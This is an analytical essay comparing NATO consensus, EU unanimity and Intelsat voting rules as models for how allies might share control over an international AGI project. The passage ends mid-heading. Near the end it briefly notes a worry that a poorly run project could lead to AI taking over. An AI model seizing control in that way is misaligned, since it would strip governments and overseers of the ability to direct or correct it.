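NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to drive Slobodan Milosevic's forces out of Kosovo. The campaign had no UN authorisation, and the consent of 19 governments was meant to give it some legitimacy. The alliance expected the bombing to last about two days and had approved only about 50 targets when it started. By June the list had grown to more than 900. Allied governments reviewed targets throughout the campaign and refused some of them.

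Press reports said all 19 governments approved each target, and some later accounts say this was true for the first few weeks. According to the Congressional Research Service and Benjamin Lambeth's study for the research organisation RAND, *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (2001), the Council instead approved phases of the campaign, first against air defences, then other military targets, and finally sensitive targets in cities. Lambeth finds that only the United States, Britain and France examined individual targets. France insisted on seeing any in Montenegro, and all three reviewed those that were politically sensitive or close to civilians.

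The Council never formally approved the last phase. Solana told the ambassadors how he interpreted their discussion and said he hoped they could go along with it, and nobody stopped him. His approach got NATO past a deadlock, but it also shows how far an official can go beyond what members have explicitly agreed to when they would prefer not to be asked.

The fullest official account of the harm from delay is *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO. Review by people senior to the commanding general often added two weeks to a target's approval. Of the 778 fixed targets he approved, 495 needed someone more senior to agree, and more than 150 were still waiting when the war ended. Approvals also came piecemeal. Planners who wanted to shut down an oil refinery got permission for only some of the targets they submitted, so the refinery was never completely disabled.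 Some senior American officials told the auditors that the war had lasted two or three times as long as it needed to.

That estimate is the opinion of officers who favoured hitting Belgrade hard on the first night, and they may have been wrong about how Milosevic would have reacted. But the slow start did harm civilians. Lambeth argues that it gave Milosevic time and encouragement to speed up the expulsion of Kosovo's Albanians, which his forces had largely completed before the bombing could stop it. Nearly a million people had fled by the end of the war, and they returned only after he gave in.

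Foreign vetoes account for only part of the delay. Wesley Clark, the American general in command, recalled that the Pentagon, the White House and the British government did the most to delay attacks on the later categories of target, while France and others objected occasionally. The American officers also disagreed. Clark wanted to attack Serbian troops in Kosovo, while his air commander, Michael Short, wanted to bomb power plants and ministries around Belgrade. An American-only campaign would evidently still have had more than one person to satisfy, though fewer than the NATO campaign had.

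The harm that the reviews prevented is harder to measure. Lambeth estimates that stray attacks killed no more than 500 civilians in a campaign that used some 28,000 bombs and missiles, and nobody knows how many more would have died without the refusals. Some objections were eccentric, such as the Netherlands' opposition to bombing Milosevic's palace because a Rembrandt hung on the ground floor. Others improved the attack. France refused to approve strikes on certain power lines because a hospital stood nearby. This led the Americans to reveal a secret weapon that would short out the lines with graphite fibres for a few hours instead of destroying them, and France agreed to its use. Ideally, an ally reviewing the use of an AGI system would prompt roughly the same kind of disclosure and a similar shift to less harmful methods.

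The reviews may also have made the war possible. GAO reports that some senior American officials doubted the campaign would have begun if certain allies had expected it to last almost three months. Peters, Johnson and colleagues (2001), in *Operation Allied Force*, likewise conclude that alliance politics both made the operation possible and slowed it down. If they are right, the American officers were comparing the actual campaign with one the allies would have refused to join.

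### The American aircraft that NATO did not command

The United States carried out some of the bombing outside NATO. It kept its B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft and its cruise missiles under its own European command, where a separate team planned their targets. According to Lambeth, the Pentagon withheld the details of hundreds of these missions from the allies to keep control of the weapons and prevent leaks. American aircraft occasionally appeared unexpectedly on NATO radar screens. Short later recalled that he constantly had to tell allied leaders to trust him. Peters and colleagues found that many European governments resented being shut out.

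Targets for these aircraft went to outside review only if they were politically sensitive or near civilians, so the allies kept some influence over the most dangerous strikes. But their review could still have missed a mistake. On 7 May a B-2 bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because American planners had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency. In their official report on the war, Cohen and Shelton (2000), the American defence secretary and top general, admit that none of the databases used to check targets had the embassy's correct location. An ally relying on the same databases would have approved the strike in good faith. This is an argument for letting allies in an AGI project run their own tests on a model, since a government that sees only American test results can do little more than trust them.

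The Americans put up with allied reviews because they needed the allies. The United States supplied about 70 per cent of the aircraft, but Cohen and Shelton dismiss the idea that it could have carried out the operation alone. It depended on European airfields, airspace and supply lines. Both men had reason to be polite about the allies, but the geography makes their claim credible. It isn't obvious what an AGI project would need from allies in the way this operation needed Italian airfields. It might need chip-making equipment, until the United States had enough chips.

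### What Turkey and Hungary wanted for Finland and Sweden

Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO on 18 May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Each needed all 30 members to invite it and then ratify its accession. By the end of September, every member except Turkey and Hungary had ratified.

| | Finland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary's parliament approves | 27 March 2023 | 26 February 2024 |
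| Turkey's parliament approves | 30 March 2023 | 23 January 2024 |
| Joins NATO | 4 April 2023 | 7 March 2024 |
| Time since applying | 321 days | 659 days |
| Time since the 28th ratification | about 6 months | about 17 months |

Turkey first refused to let the accession talks begin. It accused Finland and especially Sweden of sheltering Kurdish militants, and it objected to their restrictions on arms sales to Turkey. It lifted its objection six weeks later, on 28 June 2022, when they promised not to support a Kurdish militia in Syria, to deal quickly with Turkish extradition requests and to maintain no arms embargoes against Turkey. Sweden then amended its constitution and made it a crime to take part in a terrorist organisation. Turkey let Finland join but continued to block Sweden.

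These demands were at least related to security. In July 2023 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan also demanded that the European Union reopen Turkey's path to membership, which neither NATO nor Sweden could deliver. He also tied ratification to Turkey's purchase of American F-16 fighters, which members of Congress had been holding up, partly to make him ratify. Turkey's ratification became final on 25 January 2024, and the next day the US government notified Congress of a sale worth $23 billion.

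Hungary never published a list of demands. Its politicians complained that Swedes had insulted Hungarian democracy, a grievance that had more to do with Hungary's disputes in the EU than with NATO. On 23 February 2024 the Swedish prime minister visited Budapest, and the two governments announced that Hungary would buy four more Swedish fighter aircraft. Hungary's parliament approved Sweden's membership three days later.

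Neither Turkey nor Hungary opposed Swedish membership in principle, so both could eventually be won over with concessions, but the bargaining took 22 months from Sweden's application. The United States, which wanted Sweden in, granted part of what Turkey asked for. Turkey could be patient because waiting did it very little harm, while Sweden spent the time near Russia, which was at war, without a guarantee under Article 5. Britain and others had promised to help if Russia attacked. Russia did not attack, so the delay did Sweden little harm.

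American senators were furious, and one called Turkey an unfaithful ally. But Michel notes that no allied government questioned the consensus rule that let Turkey do this.

An AGI project would offer more chances for this sort of bargaining, since members would want computing power, early access to models and a share of the revenue. A government would do little harm by delaying the admission of a new partner for two years. If it could also delay the repair of a dangerous system, it could demand more for its consent as the danger grew.

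### Did it restrain the United States?

In Kosovo, the NATO allies restrained the United States to a degree. They narrowed the list of targets, kept American planes away from some of them, and helped make the campaign more gradual than American officers wanted. The operation was joint and depended on the allies' territory.

NATO's consensus rule did not stop the invasion of Iraq, which the United States carried out with a coalition of willing governments. Turkey obstructed the invasion more than any other ally did. On 1 March 2003 its parliament voted on whether to let American troops attack Iraq from Turkish territory. The motion got 264 votes to 250, but with 19 abstentions it fell three votes short of the required majority, and the Americans had to send the division meant for northern Iraq to Kuwait instead. Turkey could block that part of the plan because it controlled its border, a power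 that three allies had not gained from their formal veto in Brussels.

The same limit applies to nuclear weapons. NATO has a procedure for agreeing to a nuclear strike by its own forces, but if the United States did not get agreement in time, it could still use other nuclear weapons alone. Michel's FOI memo treats this as a core principle that is almost certain not to change. Britain had a right to refuse under the Quebec Agreement, but under NATO's arrangements it and the other members can refuse only to make the strike a NATO one.

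NATO also cannot act against its strongest member. In January 2025 Trump declined to rule out using force to take Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. Denmark could have asked for consultations under Article 4, but any NATO decision to resist the United States would have needed American consent.

A project that copied NATO's rule would therefore restrain a president only when he acted through it. If the United States kept its own AGI system outside the project, as it kept the B-2s outside NATO, the allies' veto would cover only the project, which would be less important than the American system.

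### Keeping the rule or changing it

Defenders of consensus often argue first that it gives decisions legitimacy. NATO delayed military action against Yugoslavia for several days while governments argued and civilians died in Kosovo. Officials who took part told the Congressional Research Service that getting everyone's consent had mattered more than acting quickly. Consent also makes governments more likely to carry out what they agreed to, because none of them has been outvoted on whether to send its soldiers to war. But in Afghanistan, many governments joined the consensus and then restricted where and how their troops could fight, and they lifted some of those restrictions only under pressure from commanders.

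Michel adds that NATO has done a great deal under the rule, including moving forces eastward since 2014 and agreeing in 2023 on detailed plans for defending each region. He accepts that the rule slows some decisions but blames most of NATO's slowness on political disagreement and low spending. His point about disagreement fits the theory, in which the distance between members' positions matters more than the number of members. But his best examples come from years when nearly every member feared Russia, and agreement is easy in such years under almost any rule.

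After the Turkish dispute, some American senators wanted to abolish the consensus rule. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, wrote to them that it served American interests, since no member, including the United States, would let others decide its defence commitments. The Senate settled for asking the president to raise the matter at NATO within 18 months. Another proposal would still require all members to approve an operation, but a committee of those providing forces would run it. In the Kosovo war this would have excluded only five or six of the 19 governments from the committee, since the others all sent aircraft. Some countries might then send a token force to get a seat, and others might refuse to keep paying for shared aircraft they no longer had a say over.

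The boldest proposal is majority voting. Before NATO's July 2024 summit, *NATO’s decision process has an Achilles’ heel*, from the Washington think tank Atlantic Council, urged the alliance to adopt it so that no single member could paralyse NATO on Russia's behalf. Michel thinks members would probably find it impossible to agree on a formula. Many smaller members would reject votes weighted by population, and the United States would want a guarantee that it could never be outvoted. Changing the consensus rule would also require consensus. An AGI project would be in the same position once its treaty was signed, so any emergency exceptions would have to be in the treaty from the start.

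Observador's *NATO sem consenso para abater mísseis russos* (2026) reports that NATO foreign ministers, meeting in Brussels on 2 December 2026, could not agree on whether to shoot down Russian missiles before they enter allied airspace, and that Secretary General Mark Rutte admitted the impasse. Jutarnji list's *Propala šansa da NATO postigne prijelomni dogovor* (2026), citing Politico, adds that the allies were too divided even to issue a joint statement. The standing orders that worked over Poland in 2025 evidently apply only inside allied airspace, and extending them requires a new consensus.

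Two days later, the Atlantic Council's *NATO shouldn’t wait for consensus to counter Russian attacks* (2026) argued that the alliance should back individual members and voluntary coalitions instead, and noted that some allies are already moving their defences forward. They can do this because each has its own missiles and border to defend. Partners in an AGI project would have no such alternative if the only off switch were in an American data centre.

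## The unanimity rule in the European Union

In the European Union, the same 27 governments decide some matters unanimously and others by qualified majority, and researchers have measured how long each kind of decision takes. This makes the delay caused by vetoes easier to estimate than in NATO, which has only one way of deciding.

### Which matters need everyone

Member governments adopt laws in the Council of the European Union, usually together with the European Parliament. The Council's *How does the Council vote?* describes qualified majority as the default and unanimity as the rule for a limited number of matters. These include most foreign and defence policy, sanctions, taxation, the long-term budget and the admission of new members. Every government must agree to changes to the EU's treaties, and every country must then ratify them. Buchanan and Tullock would have expected roughly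 this division, with the strictest rule for decisions that could hurt a member most.

About 80 per cent of EU laws pass by qualified majority, according to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*. At least 55 per cent of the states, now 15 of 27, must vote in favour, and they must have at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Opponents need at least four states to block a law, however many people they represent. The required share of states rises to 72 per cent, or 20 states, when the proposal comes from neither the European Commission (the EU's executive) nor the EU's foreign policy chief.

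An abstention counts as a vote against under qualified majority but, according to Eurofound's *Council voting procedure*, does not stop a decision under unanimity. A government can therefore let a measure that requires unanimity through without supporting it, much as Greece did in NATO over Kosovo.

Tsebelis (2005), in *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCs*, estimated how much the voting threshold matters by counting the coalitions that could pass a law. An EU of 25 members had about 33.5 million possible combinations of supporters and opponents. Under the voting weights then in force, 3.6 per cent of them could pass a law, and under the 55 and 65 per cent thresholds about 10 per cent could. Under unanimity, ignoring abstentions, only one combination could. The count leaves out what governments want, as Tsebelis concedes, so winning coalitions may be a small share of the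 total and still form often if their members agree.

In practice, opponents can also delay a majority decision. The research centre CVCE describes a rule that lets them have the vote postponed for more talks, even if they have only a little over half the support needed for a blocking minority.

### How much time majority voting saves

Most researchers measure the time between the Commission's proposal and the Council's decision. They use survival analysis, which can account for proposals that are still pending. Leaving those out would make a slow voting rule look faster than it is.

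*Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union* (Schulz and König 2000) analyses every proposal for binding legislation over eleven years, and *Divergence or convergence?* (König 2007) extends the period. *In the Shadow of the Vote?* (Golub 1999) covers only directives, which are laws that set a goal and let each country write its own rules to meet it. *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making* (Golub and Ovádek 2024) uses the archives of the 1970s. *Too Big to Run?* (Hertz and Leuffen 2011) examines whether a larger EU is slower, and *Factors behind legislative duration* (Kaveshnikov and Domanov 2022) covers the most recent period.

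| Study | Years | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golub and Ovádek | 1973–76 | 1,616 proposals | In 1973–74, majority voting made the rate of adoption about 5 times as high for directives and 1.4 times for regulations |
| Golub (1999) | 1974–95 | 1,262 proposed directives | Majority voting took 74% less time until 1979, 13% less afterwards |
| Schulz and König | 1984–94 | 5,183 proposals | Unanimity took more than 4.8 times as long |
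| König | 1984–99 | 9,131 proposals | Majority voting was faster (no percentage given) |
| Hertz and Leuffen | 1976–2006 | all proposals | More members made lawmaking slower |
| Kaveshnikov and Domanov | 1990–2019 | 1,124 adopted directives | The voting rule made no difference after 2004 |

The main disagreement is about whether majority voting still saves time. Golub attributed the shrinking advantage after 1979 to Margaret Thatcher, who became British prime minister that year and fought the other governments over the budget. But his "Thatcher effect" is a variable for all proposals made from 1979 on, so it would also capture the effect of anything else that changed that year. He also found that majority decisions became 91 per cent slower after 1993, and suspected a "veto culture" in which governments avoid outvoting each other. That estimate was only weakly significant, and not significant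 in two alternative models.

In *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making*, Golub (2007) then rejected the methods of all four earlier survival studies, presumably including his own. Using a different model, he found that majority voting had sped up the adoption of the most important laws throughout the EU's history.

Kaveshnikov and Domanov's result is the most awkward for supporters of majority voting, but they counted only directives that the Council had adopted, so their data exclude proposals blocked by a veto.

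The studies also disagree about enlargement. Hertz and Leuffen found that new members slowed the EU down, while Golub found that they did not slow it down or even sped it up. Kaveshnikov and Domanov found that only the 1995 enlargement had slowed it. The absorption rule may explain some of this, and König's evidence suggests that the distance between members' views also matters. He estimated governments' positions from their parties' election manifestos and found that laws on farming, trade and the single market took longer when the most extreme governments were further apart. This tests Tsebelis's theory for an alliance more closely than the studies of coalition parties do, because governments cast the votes.

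This evidence is observational. The treaties reserve unanimity for sensitive subjects, which would probably take longer under any rule, and controlling for broad policy areas removes only part of that difference. Schulz and König also found that the advantage of majority voting came in the first 300 days. After that, a pending proposal had about the same chance of adoption under either rule. Majority voting may therefore help most with proposals that few governments strongly oppose.

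Majority voting is too slow for an emergency. In Schulz and König's data, four in five proposals needed only a majority, yet the median decision still took 156 days. An AGI council that had to halt a model within hours would need standing orders like those of NATO's pilots, as well as a lower voting threshold.

### The joint-decision trap

In *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf argued that unanimity does more harm in a permanent organisation than in a single negotiation. Governments that fail to agree on a new venture can each act alone, but when they already run a policy together, such as the EU's farm subsidies, failure to agree leaves the old policy in force, and no member can replace it with a national one. A government that profits from the policy can keep it going for everyone, long after the others have turned against it. It can also block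 any attempt to abolish the unanimity rule, because that too requires unanimity.

A joint AGI project would be a permanent organisation of this kind, particularly if its members had given up building systems of their own.

Schulz and König quote Scharpf's view that the treaty reform of 1987, which extended majority voting, "may not make much of a difference in practice." Their own figures suggest that it did. The reform is also evidence that governments will sometimes vote to give up vetoes.

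The main reply to Scharpf is that governments can avoid deadlock by bargaining. Those who want a change can pay the reluctant member, give way on something else, or promise their support on a later question. Schulz and König argue that such package deals produce decisions where the simple model predicts deadlock, but take time to arrange. On this view, unanimity mostly delays decisions rather than preventing them.

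This addresses only half of Scharpf's argument, because he also worried that the policies would be bad. A compromise that satisfies 27 governments may be expensive or too weak to work. Schulz and König did not try to measure the quality of policies because they considered it too subjective. Package deals are also easier to make in an organisation that handles hundreds of laws a year than in a project with one product.

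### What Hungary asked for

Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister until 2026, used the veto more than any other EU leader after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On 14 December 2023, he opposed opening membership talks with Ukraine but left the room while the other 26 leaders agreed to open them. That night he vetoed €50 billion in loans and grants to keep the Ukrainian state running. The day before, the Commission had released about €10 billion of frozen EU funds to Hungary. It said Hungary had met the conditions on judicial independence, but many members of the European Parliament suspected a payoff.

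The leaders approved the €50 billion on 1 February 2024, seven weeks after the veto. Orbán had wanted an annual vote on whether to continue the aid, which would have given him a new veto each year. He got an annual debate and a possible review after two years. His position was weak because the other governments were preparing to lend the money without him.

The European Peace Facility, a fund outside the EU budget, repays governments for weapons they give to Ukraine, and each payment needs unanimous approval. Hungary began blocking payments in May 2023, complaining that Ukraine had listed a Hungarian bank as a sponsor of the war. Ukraine suspended the listing that autumn, but Hungary kept blocking payments, and the backlog grew to more than €6 billion.

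The EU's sanctions on Russia gave Orbán a regular opportunity to demand concessions, because they lapsed unless all the governments renewed them every six months. In January 2025 he held out until the Commission issued a statement on energy security. In March the other governments dropped a few people from the sanctions list to get the rest renewed. Other leaders adopted his tactic, and that summer Slovakia held up a new package of sanctions while it sought assurances about the loss of Russian gas.

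In February 2026 Hungary blocked another sanctions package and a €90 billion loan to Ukraine because Russian oil had stopped arriving through a pipeline that crosses Ukraine. Both measures passed in April, after the oil started flowing again and Orbán lost an election.

Most of these vetoes fit the reply to Scharpf, since the governments eventually agreed on a concession or found a way around the veto. The sanctions never lapsed. But meeting a demand did not always end the veto, and Ukraine had to plan its budget and defence without knowing when the money would come.

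### The veto after Orbán

Hungary's vetoes continued after Péter Magyar succeeded Orbán as prime minister in May 2026, so they were not only Orbán's doing. Euronews' *EU dämpft Ukraines Beitrittspläne wegen Ungarns Widerstand* (2026) reports that in June the EU scaled back its timetable for Ukraine's membership because of Hungarian resistance. On 1 September Hungary refused for the third time to approve preparatory work on two groups of negotiating topics. Népszava's *Blokkolta a Magyar-kormány Ukrajna EU-csatlakozási folyamatának folytatását* (2026) reports that Hungary first wanted progress on the rights of the Hungarian minority in Ukraine. Euronews published *Another Hungarian veto slows Ukraine's EU accession process* (2026) a week later.

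Ukraine then changed its rules on minority languages. *Ukraine's last two EU negotiation blocks stay shut* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Hungary responded by unblocking only half of the remaining talks. Two negotiation blocks were still closed on 27 October.

A defender of vetoes could fairly count this as a success, since a small minority may have gained some protection that no majority vote in Brussels would have secured. It also means that a change of government can reduce the differences between members without ending them. An AGI treaty would give vetoes to countries, and nobody can know who will govern those countries in ten years.

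### Ways round a veto

Constructive abstention lets a government stay out of a foreign policy decision while accepting that it binds the EU as a whole. Austria, Ireland and Malta used it in 2022 so that the others could fund weapons for Ukraine. Constructive abstention cannot stop a government that is determined to veto, but abstaining can affect later decisions. In 2024 the EU bought arms for Ukraine with profits earned on frozen Russian assets. Hungary had abstained when the others agreed to set the money aside, and the EU's foreign policy chief argued that it therefore had no vote on how to spend it.

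Under enhanced cooperation, at least nine members can go ahead without the rest. The EU used this in December 2025 for the €90 billion loan to Ukraine, excusing Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic from the cost. But the plan used the EU's budget as security, so the EU had to amend its long-term budget, which required all 27 governments to agree. Hungary blocked the loan in February by withholding its agreement. An AGI treaty that let willing members act alone would fail in the same way if they still needed unanimous approval to use a shared data centre or budget.

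The treaties also contain "passerelle" clauses, which let EU leaders move a subject from unanimity to majority voting without a full treaty change. *Does EU enlargement require voting reform?*, from the Centre for European Reform think tank, notes that such options are limited and often need unanimity themselves.

### Article 122 and the frozen assets

On 12 December 2025, the Council bypassed the unanimity rule to keep about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's assets frozen in the EU. The freeze had depended on the same six-monthly renewal as the other sanctions, so one government could have released the money by refusing to renew. The Council banned the money's return using Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows a qualified majority to take measures "appropriate to the economic situation". Hungary and Slovakia voted against.

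This changed the default as well as the threshold. The freeze now continues until a qualified majority ends it, so a government that wants the money released needs at least 14 others on its side. The UN mandates worked the opposite way, expiring unless renewed. For an AGI project, the equivalent would be a safety limit that stays in force until most members vote to lift it.

Hungary objected that freezing a foreign state's assets is foreign policy and needs unanimity, and that the Council had chosen an economic clause to avoid a veto. Article 122 applies "without prejudice to any other procedures" in the treaties, which critics take to mean that it cannot replace the sanctions procedure. The article also gives the European Parliament no vote. Supporters replied that returning such a sum to Russia would prolong the war and seriously damage Europe's economy. Their argument is plausible, but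 the danger had existed since 2022. The Council acted when a renewal vote was approaching, so avoiding the veto was clearly at least part of the purpose.

Governments have also changed the legal basis of proposals to require unanimity. Golub and Ovádek examined 21 proposals on farm tariffs in 1973–76 for which the Commission had chosen a legal basis that allowed majority voting. The Council switched 19 of them to one that required unanimity. An AGI treaty would need an independent body to settle which voting rule applies to a decision.

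Belgium had more influence than its vote gave it. Most of the Russian assets are in Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels, and the Commission wanted to lend Ukraine money against them. Belgium objected because it feared having to repay Russia if it lost in court. The other governments could probably have outvoted Belgium, but they were unwilling to do so and chose the €90 billion loan instead. Belgium's influence came from holding the assets, as Turkey's came from controlling its border in 2003. An ally that hosts an AGI project's data centres might have similar influence.

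### Article 7 and governments that protect each other

Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union is the EU's procedure against a member that breaches its basic values, including the rule of law. It is the most direct test of whether vetoes check abuse. First, four-fifths of the members may declare a clear risk of a serious breach. A qualified majority can suspend some of the country's rights, including its vote, but only after the other members' leaders unanimously find that a serious and persistent breach exists.

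The Commission started the procedure against Poland in December 2017, mainly over political control of the courts, and the European Parliament started it against Hungary in September 2018. The accused government cannot vote, but its allies can, and Orbán promised to veto any punishment of Poland, while the Polish government promised the same for Hungary. The Council held hearings for years without voting even on the first stage, which needed only a four-fifths majority. This was presumably in part because the next stage looked hopeless, but many governments were also reluctant to condemn a fellow member. The Commission closed the Polish case in May 2024, after Polish voters had changed their government.

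Withholding money worked somewhat better. In 2020 the EU adopted a regulation that lets a qualified majority withhold funds when breaches of the rule of law endanger the EU budget. Hungary and Poland tried to stop it by vetoing the EU's long-term budget and pandemic recovery fund, and won a delay while the EU's court considered the regulation. In December 2022 the Council froze €6.3 billion intended for Hungary. Orbán made some changes to the courts but governed for another three years, until he lost an election.

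In these cases the veto protected the governments accused of abuse. But the high threshold is also meant to protect members that have broken no rule, because a bare majority might be tempted to suspend an inconvenient country's vote. The freezing of Hungary's funds suggests a compromise for an AGI project, in which a qualified majority could restrict a member's access to the system but could not expel that member. Under a unanimity rule, a president who misused AGI would need only one loyal ally to block sanctions, even if the accused country were excluded from the vote.

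### Why small states keep the rule

CER reports that smaller members in particular resist majority voting because they fear losing influence. Malta has about 0.1 per cent of the EU's population, so it contributes almost nothing towards the 65 per cent population threshold, but under unanimity its refusal counts as much as Germany's. A large country that loses a vote on foreign policy can often still act effectively alone, but Malta cannot. Ireland has long used the veto to defend its low corporate taxes, and neutral countries do not want others to decide their defence policy.

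Vetoes can hurt small states too. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania border Russia, and each delay in helping Ukraine arguably made them less safe.

The Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (SIEPS, 2025) argues that meaningful reform depends on what large states offer small ones. It suggests adjusting the qualified majority, requiring a larger one, or letting some countries opt out of certain policies. Without such offers, it expects the voting rules to change little, even if the EU admits more members. Small allies in an AGI project would have the same reasons to insist on a veto, plus a stronger one, because the United States has more power over them than Germany has over Malta.

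## Allied votes in Intelsat and in the proposed "Intelsat for AGI"

A detailed proposal to give American allies a say over AGI is modelled on the voting rules of Intelsat, the organisation that owned and ran the first global network of communications satellites. Belgium, Denmark and the Netherlands joined Intelsat in 1964 even though the United States had more votes than all the other members combined.

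The United States had the money and technology to build the network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the US government wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and imposing a system on other countries would have spoiled it. The United States also needed foreign governments to accept ground stations and reserve radio frequencies. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised that their technology was too far behind, and negotiated for the best terms they could get.

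### Sixty per cent of the votes, and 12.5 more

Each member's votes matched its share of the investment, which depended on a forecast of its international telephone traffic. Domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres also counted, so calls to Hawaii and Puerto Rico raised the American share, which came to 60.1 per cent. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17 per cent between them, and the original members' shares shrank in proportion. Forethought puts the lowest possible American share at 50.5 per cent, but reducing 60.1 by 17 per cent gives 49.9. A starting share of 61 per cent would give 50.6, so the true starting share was probably nearer 61.

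Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), Intelsat's governing committee had to try for unanimity. If it failed, a majority of the votes cast decided ordinary matters, and the United States could supply that majority alone. Fourteen important matters, including the type of satellite, budgets, launches, large contracts and charges for using the system, required at least 12.5 more votes in favour than the largest member held.

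With the United States at 60.1 votes, a proposal on one of these matters needed 72.6. The other members had only 39.9, so the United States could block any such proposal but could not pass one by itself. To win alone, the others would have needed 12.5 votes more than the United States, so it would have kept its veto even without a majority, unless its share fell to 43.75 or less.

The United States also had the advantage of writing most of the proposals. COMSAT, a private company that Congress had set up, managed the system and cast the American vote. It recommended which satellites to build and evaluated the bids for large contracts before the committee voted on them. The allies had leverage over COMSAT because its fee as manager was one of the fourteen matters.

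### What changed after sixty days

The European governments had negotiated as a bloc, and together they held about 31 per cent of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan held 8.5 per cent between them. The Americans had insisted on bringing those three into the talks as a counterweight to Europe, but their combined votes fell short of 12.5 per cent. If the Europeans voted together, they could block all fourteen matters.

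On four of the matters, they could do so for only sixty days. If the committee had still not agreed on the type of satellite, a budget category, a contract or a launch, the requirement fell from 12.5 extra votes to 8.5. The United States could then go ahead with the votes of Canada, Australia and Japan. A quorum also required members holding 8.5 votes beyond those of the United States, so the Europeans could not prevent a decision by not attending.

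If any one of Canada, Australia and Japan had not voted with the United States, Europe would have regained its veto. As new countries joined, every member's share shrank and the three countries' combined vote fell below 8.5, so the United States also needed the support of a new member or a European country.

The lower requirement applied only to decisions needed to get the first global system working. The Europeans could still indefinitely block decisions on charges, the terms for admitting new members and the committee's own rules. The treaty therefore limited vetoes only where delay would hold up the satellites, and even there the United States needed the support of at least one ally. An AGI treaty could copy this approach with a much shorter deadline, though a government that knew the voting requirement was about to fall would have a reason to wait.

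According to Forethought, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. This could mean that the members wanted similar things, or that the voting rules discouraged open fights. COMSAT had a reason to change a proposal that might not get the 12.5 extra votes it needed, and the Europeans had little reason to oppose a launch they could only postpone. Voting records can't show how often COMSAT changed a proposal or the Europeans chose not to oppose one, just as they can't show how often pocket vetoes occur at the UN.

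The first satellite went up in April 1965, eight months after the treaty opened for signature, but COMSAT had ordered it before the treaty existed. The members had hoped for basic global coverage in late 1967 and got it in 1969. It is unclear whether the voting rules contributed to the delay.

### How the United States lost its majority

The 1964 terms were explicitly temporary. The Americans expected to have to give up some control later, and promised a new negotiation in return for a quick agreement that favoured them. The members aimed to have permanent terms in force by the start of 1970, but these did not take effect until February 1973. The temporary terms continued until then, so the delay gave the United States three more years with its majority.

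According to JAXA's *Article IX*, a copy of the new voting clause on the Japanese space agency's website, no member could now cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, however much it used the system. The clause split any excess equally among the rest of the board, which was to have about twenty governors plus a few for groups of small users. An important decision could pass in either of two ways:

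- At least four governors voted for it, and together they had two-thirds of the votes.
- All the governors except three voted for it, however many votes they had.

With 40 per cent of the votes, the United States could still block a proposal that relied on the two-thirds rule. But a proposal could also pass without two-thirds of the votes if all but three governors supported it, so the United States needed three other governors on its side to be sure of blocking. To pass a proposal under the two-thirds rule, it needed three other governors with at least 26.7 per cent between them. COMSAT also lost its role as manager, after a transition that lasted until 1979.

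Under the 1973 terms, the chairman ruled on whether a question was important or procedural, and two-thirds of the governors could overrule him. On procedural questions each governor had one vote. The UN Charter, by contrast, names no one to rule on who is a party to a dispute.

The United States and the Europeans both had good reasons to accept temporary American control of Intelsat. The decision that mattered most to the United States came early: it wanted geostationary satellites, which could serve poor countries cheaply. The Europeans expected their own technology to improve, which would strengthen their hand in the next negotiation. With AGI, the allies' position could instead weaken, since Forethought notes that the United States might stop needing foreign chip technology. An ally that agreed to wait until after AGI for a proper vote might have nothing left to bargain with.

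Intelsat's record is also weak evidence on whether allied votes protect against abuse. Its members argued about contracts and telephone charges, and a president could not have used the satellites to seize power.

### MacAskill's nine founders

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill adapted these rules into a proposal he calls "Intelsat for AGI". Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply. He leaves out Taiwan to make China more likely to join later.

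The United States would get 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that refrain from training frontier models, and the project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. Votes would be proportional to equity, but only countries could vote. Any country with more than 1 per cent of the investment would have a seat on the board. With equal stakes, each of the eight allies would have 1.875 per cent and a seat, but an unequal split could leave a small founder such as New Zealand without one.

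Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. A stricter test would apply to major decisions, which the draft treaty lists as:

- choosing the company that develops AGI
- setting limits on the values and rules the AI must follow, for example to prevent it from being loyal to one country or person
- deploying a model
- releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system
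- handing intellectual property to private companies
- excluding a country that wants to join and accepts the rules
- deciding whether a non-member is in good standing
- enforcing the project's agreements
- amending the treaty

The list of decisions is deliberately short. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that most of the benefits of an international project come from giving other countries influence over a few decisions. A project limited in this way is more likely to be acceptable to the US and less likely to be slowed by bureaucracy.

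MacAskill argues for a coalition on the grounds that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so the typical leader in a group is safer than one picked at random. If each of nine leaders independently had a one in ten chance of wanting absolute power, the chance that at least five did would be about 1 in 1,100. The real chance of a bad outcome would be higher, because allied leaders might go along with an American power grab out of fear or in return for favours, without wanting to be dictators themselves.

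Members would also have to stop training frontier models outside the project, which would prevent the United States from keeping a separate AGI the way it kept its stealth bombers outside NATO's command. But the project could grant exceptions, and these aren't on the list of major decisions. If a simple majority were enough to grant one, the United States could approve its own exception.

MacAskill favours an international project only tentatively. He worries that it would be slow and make worse decisions than well-regulated private companies. Bureaucracy might let competitors catch up, and incompetence might even lead to AI taking over. He also worries about concentrating power in a single project, whoever votes in it. He expects many of the details to be wrong, and he published the note as unfinished work in an area he doesn't currently plan to pursue.

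### Two-thirds of what?

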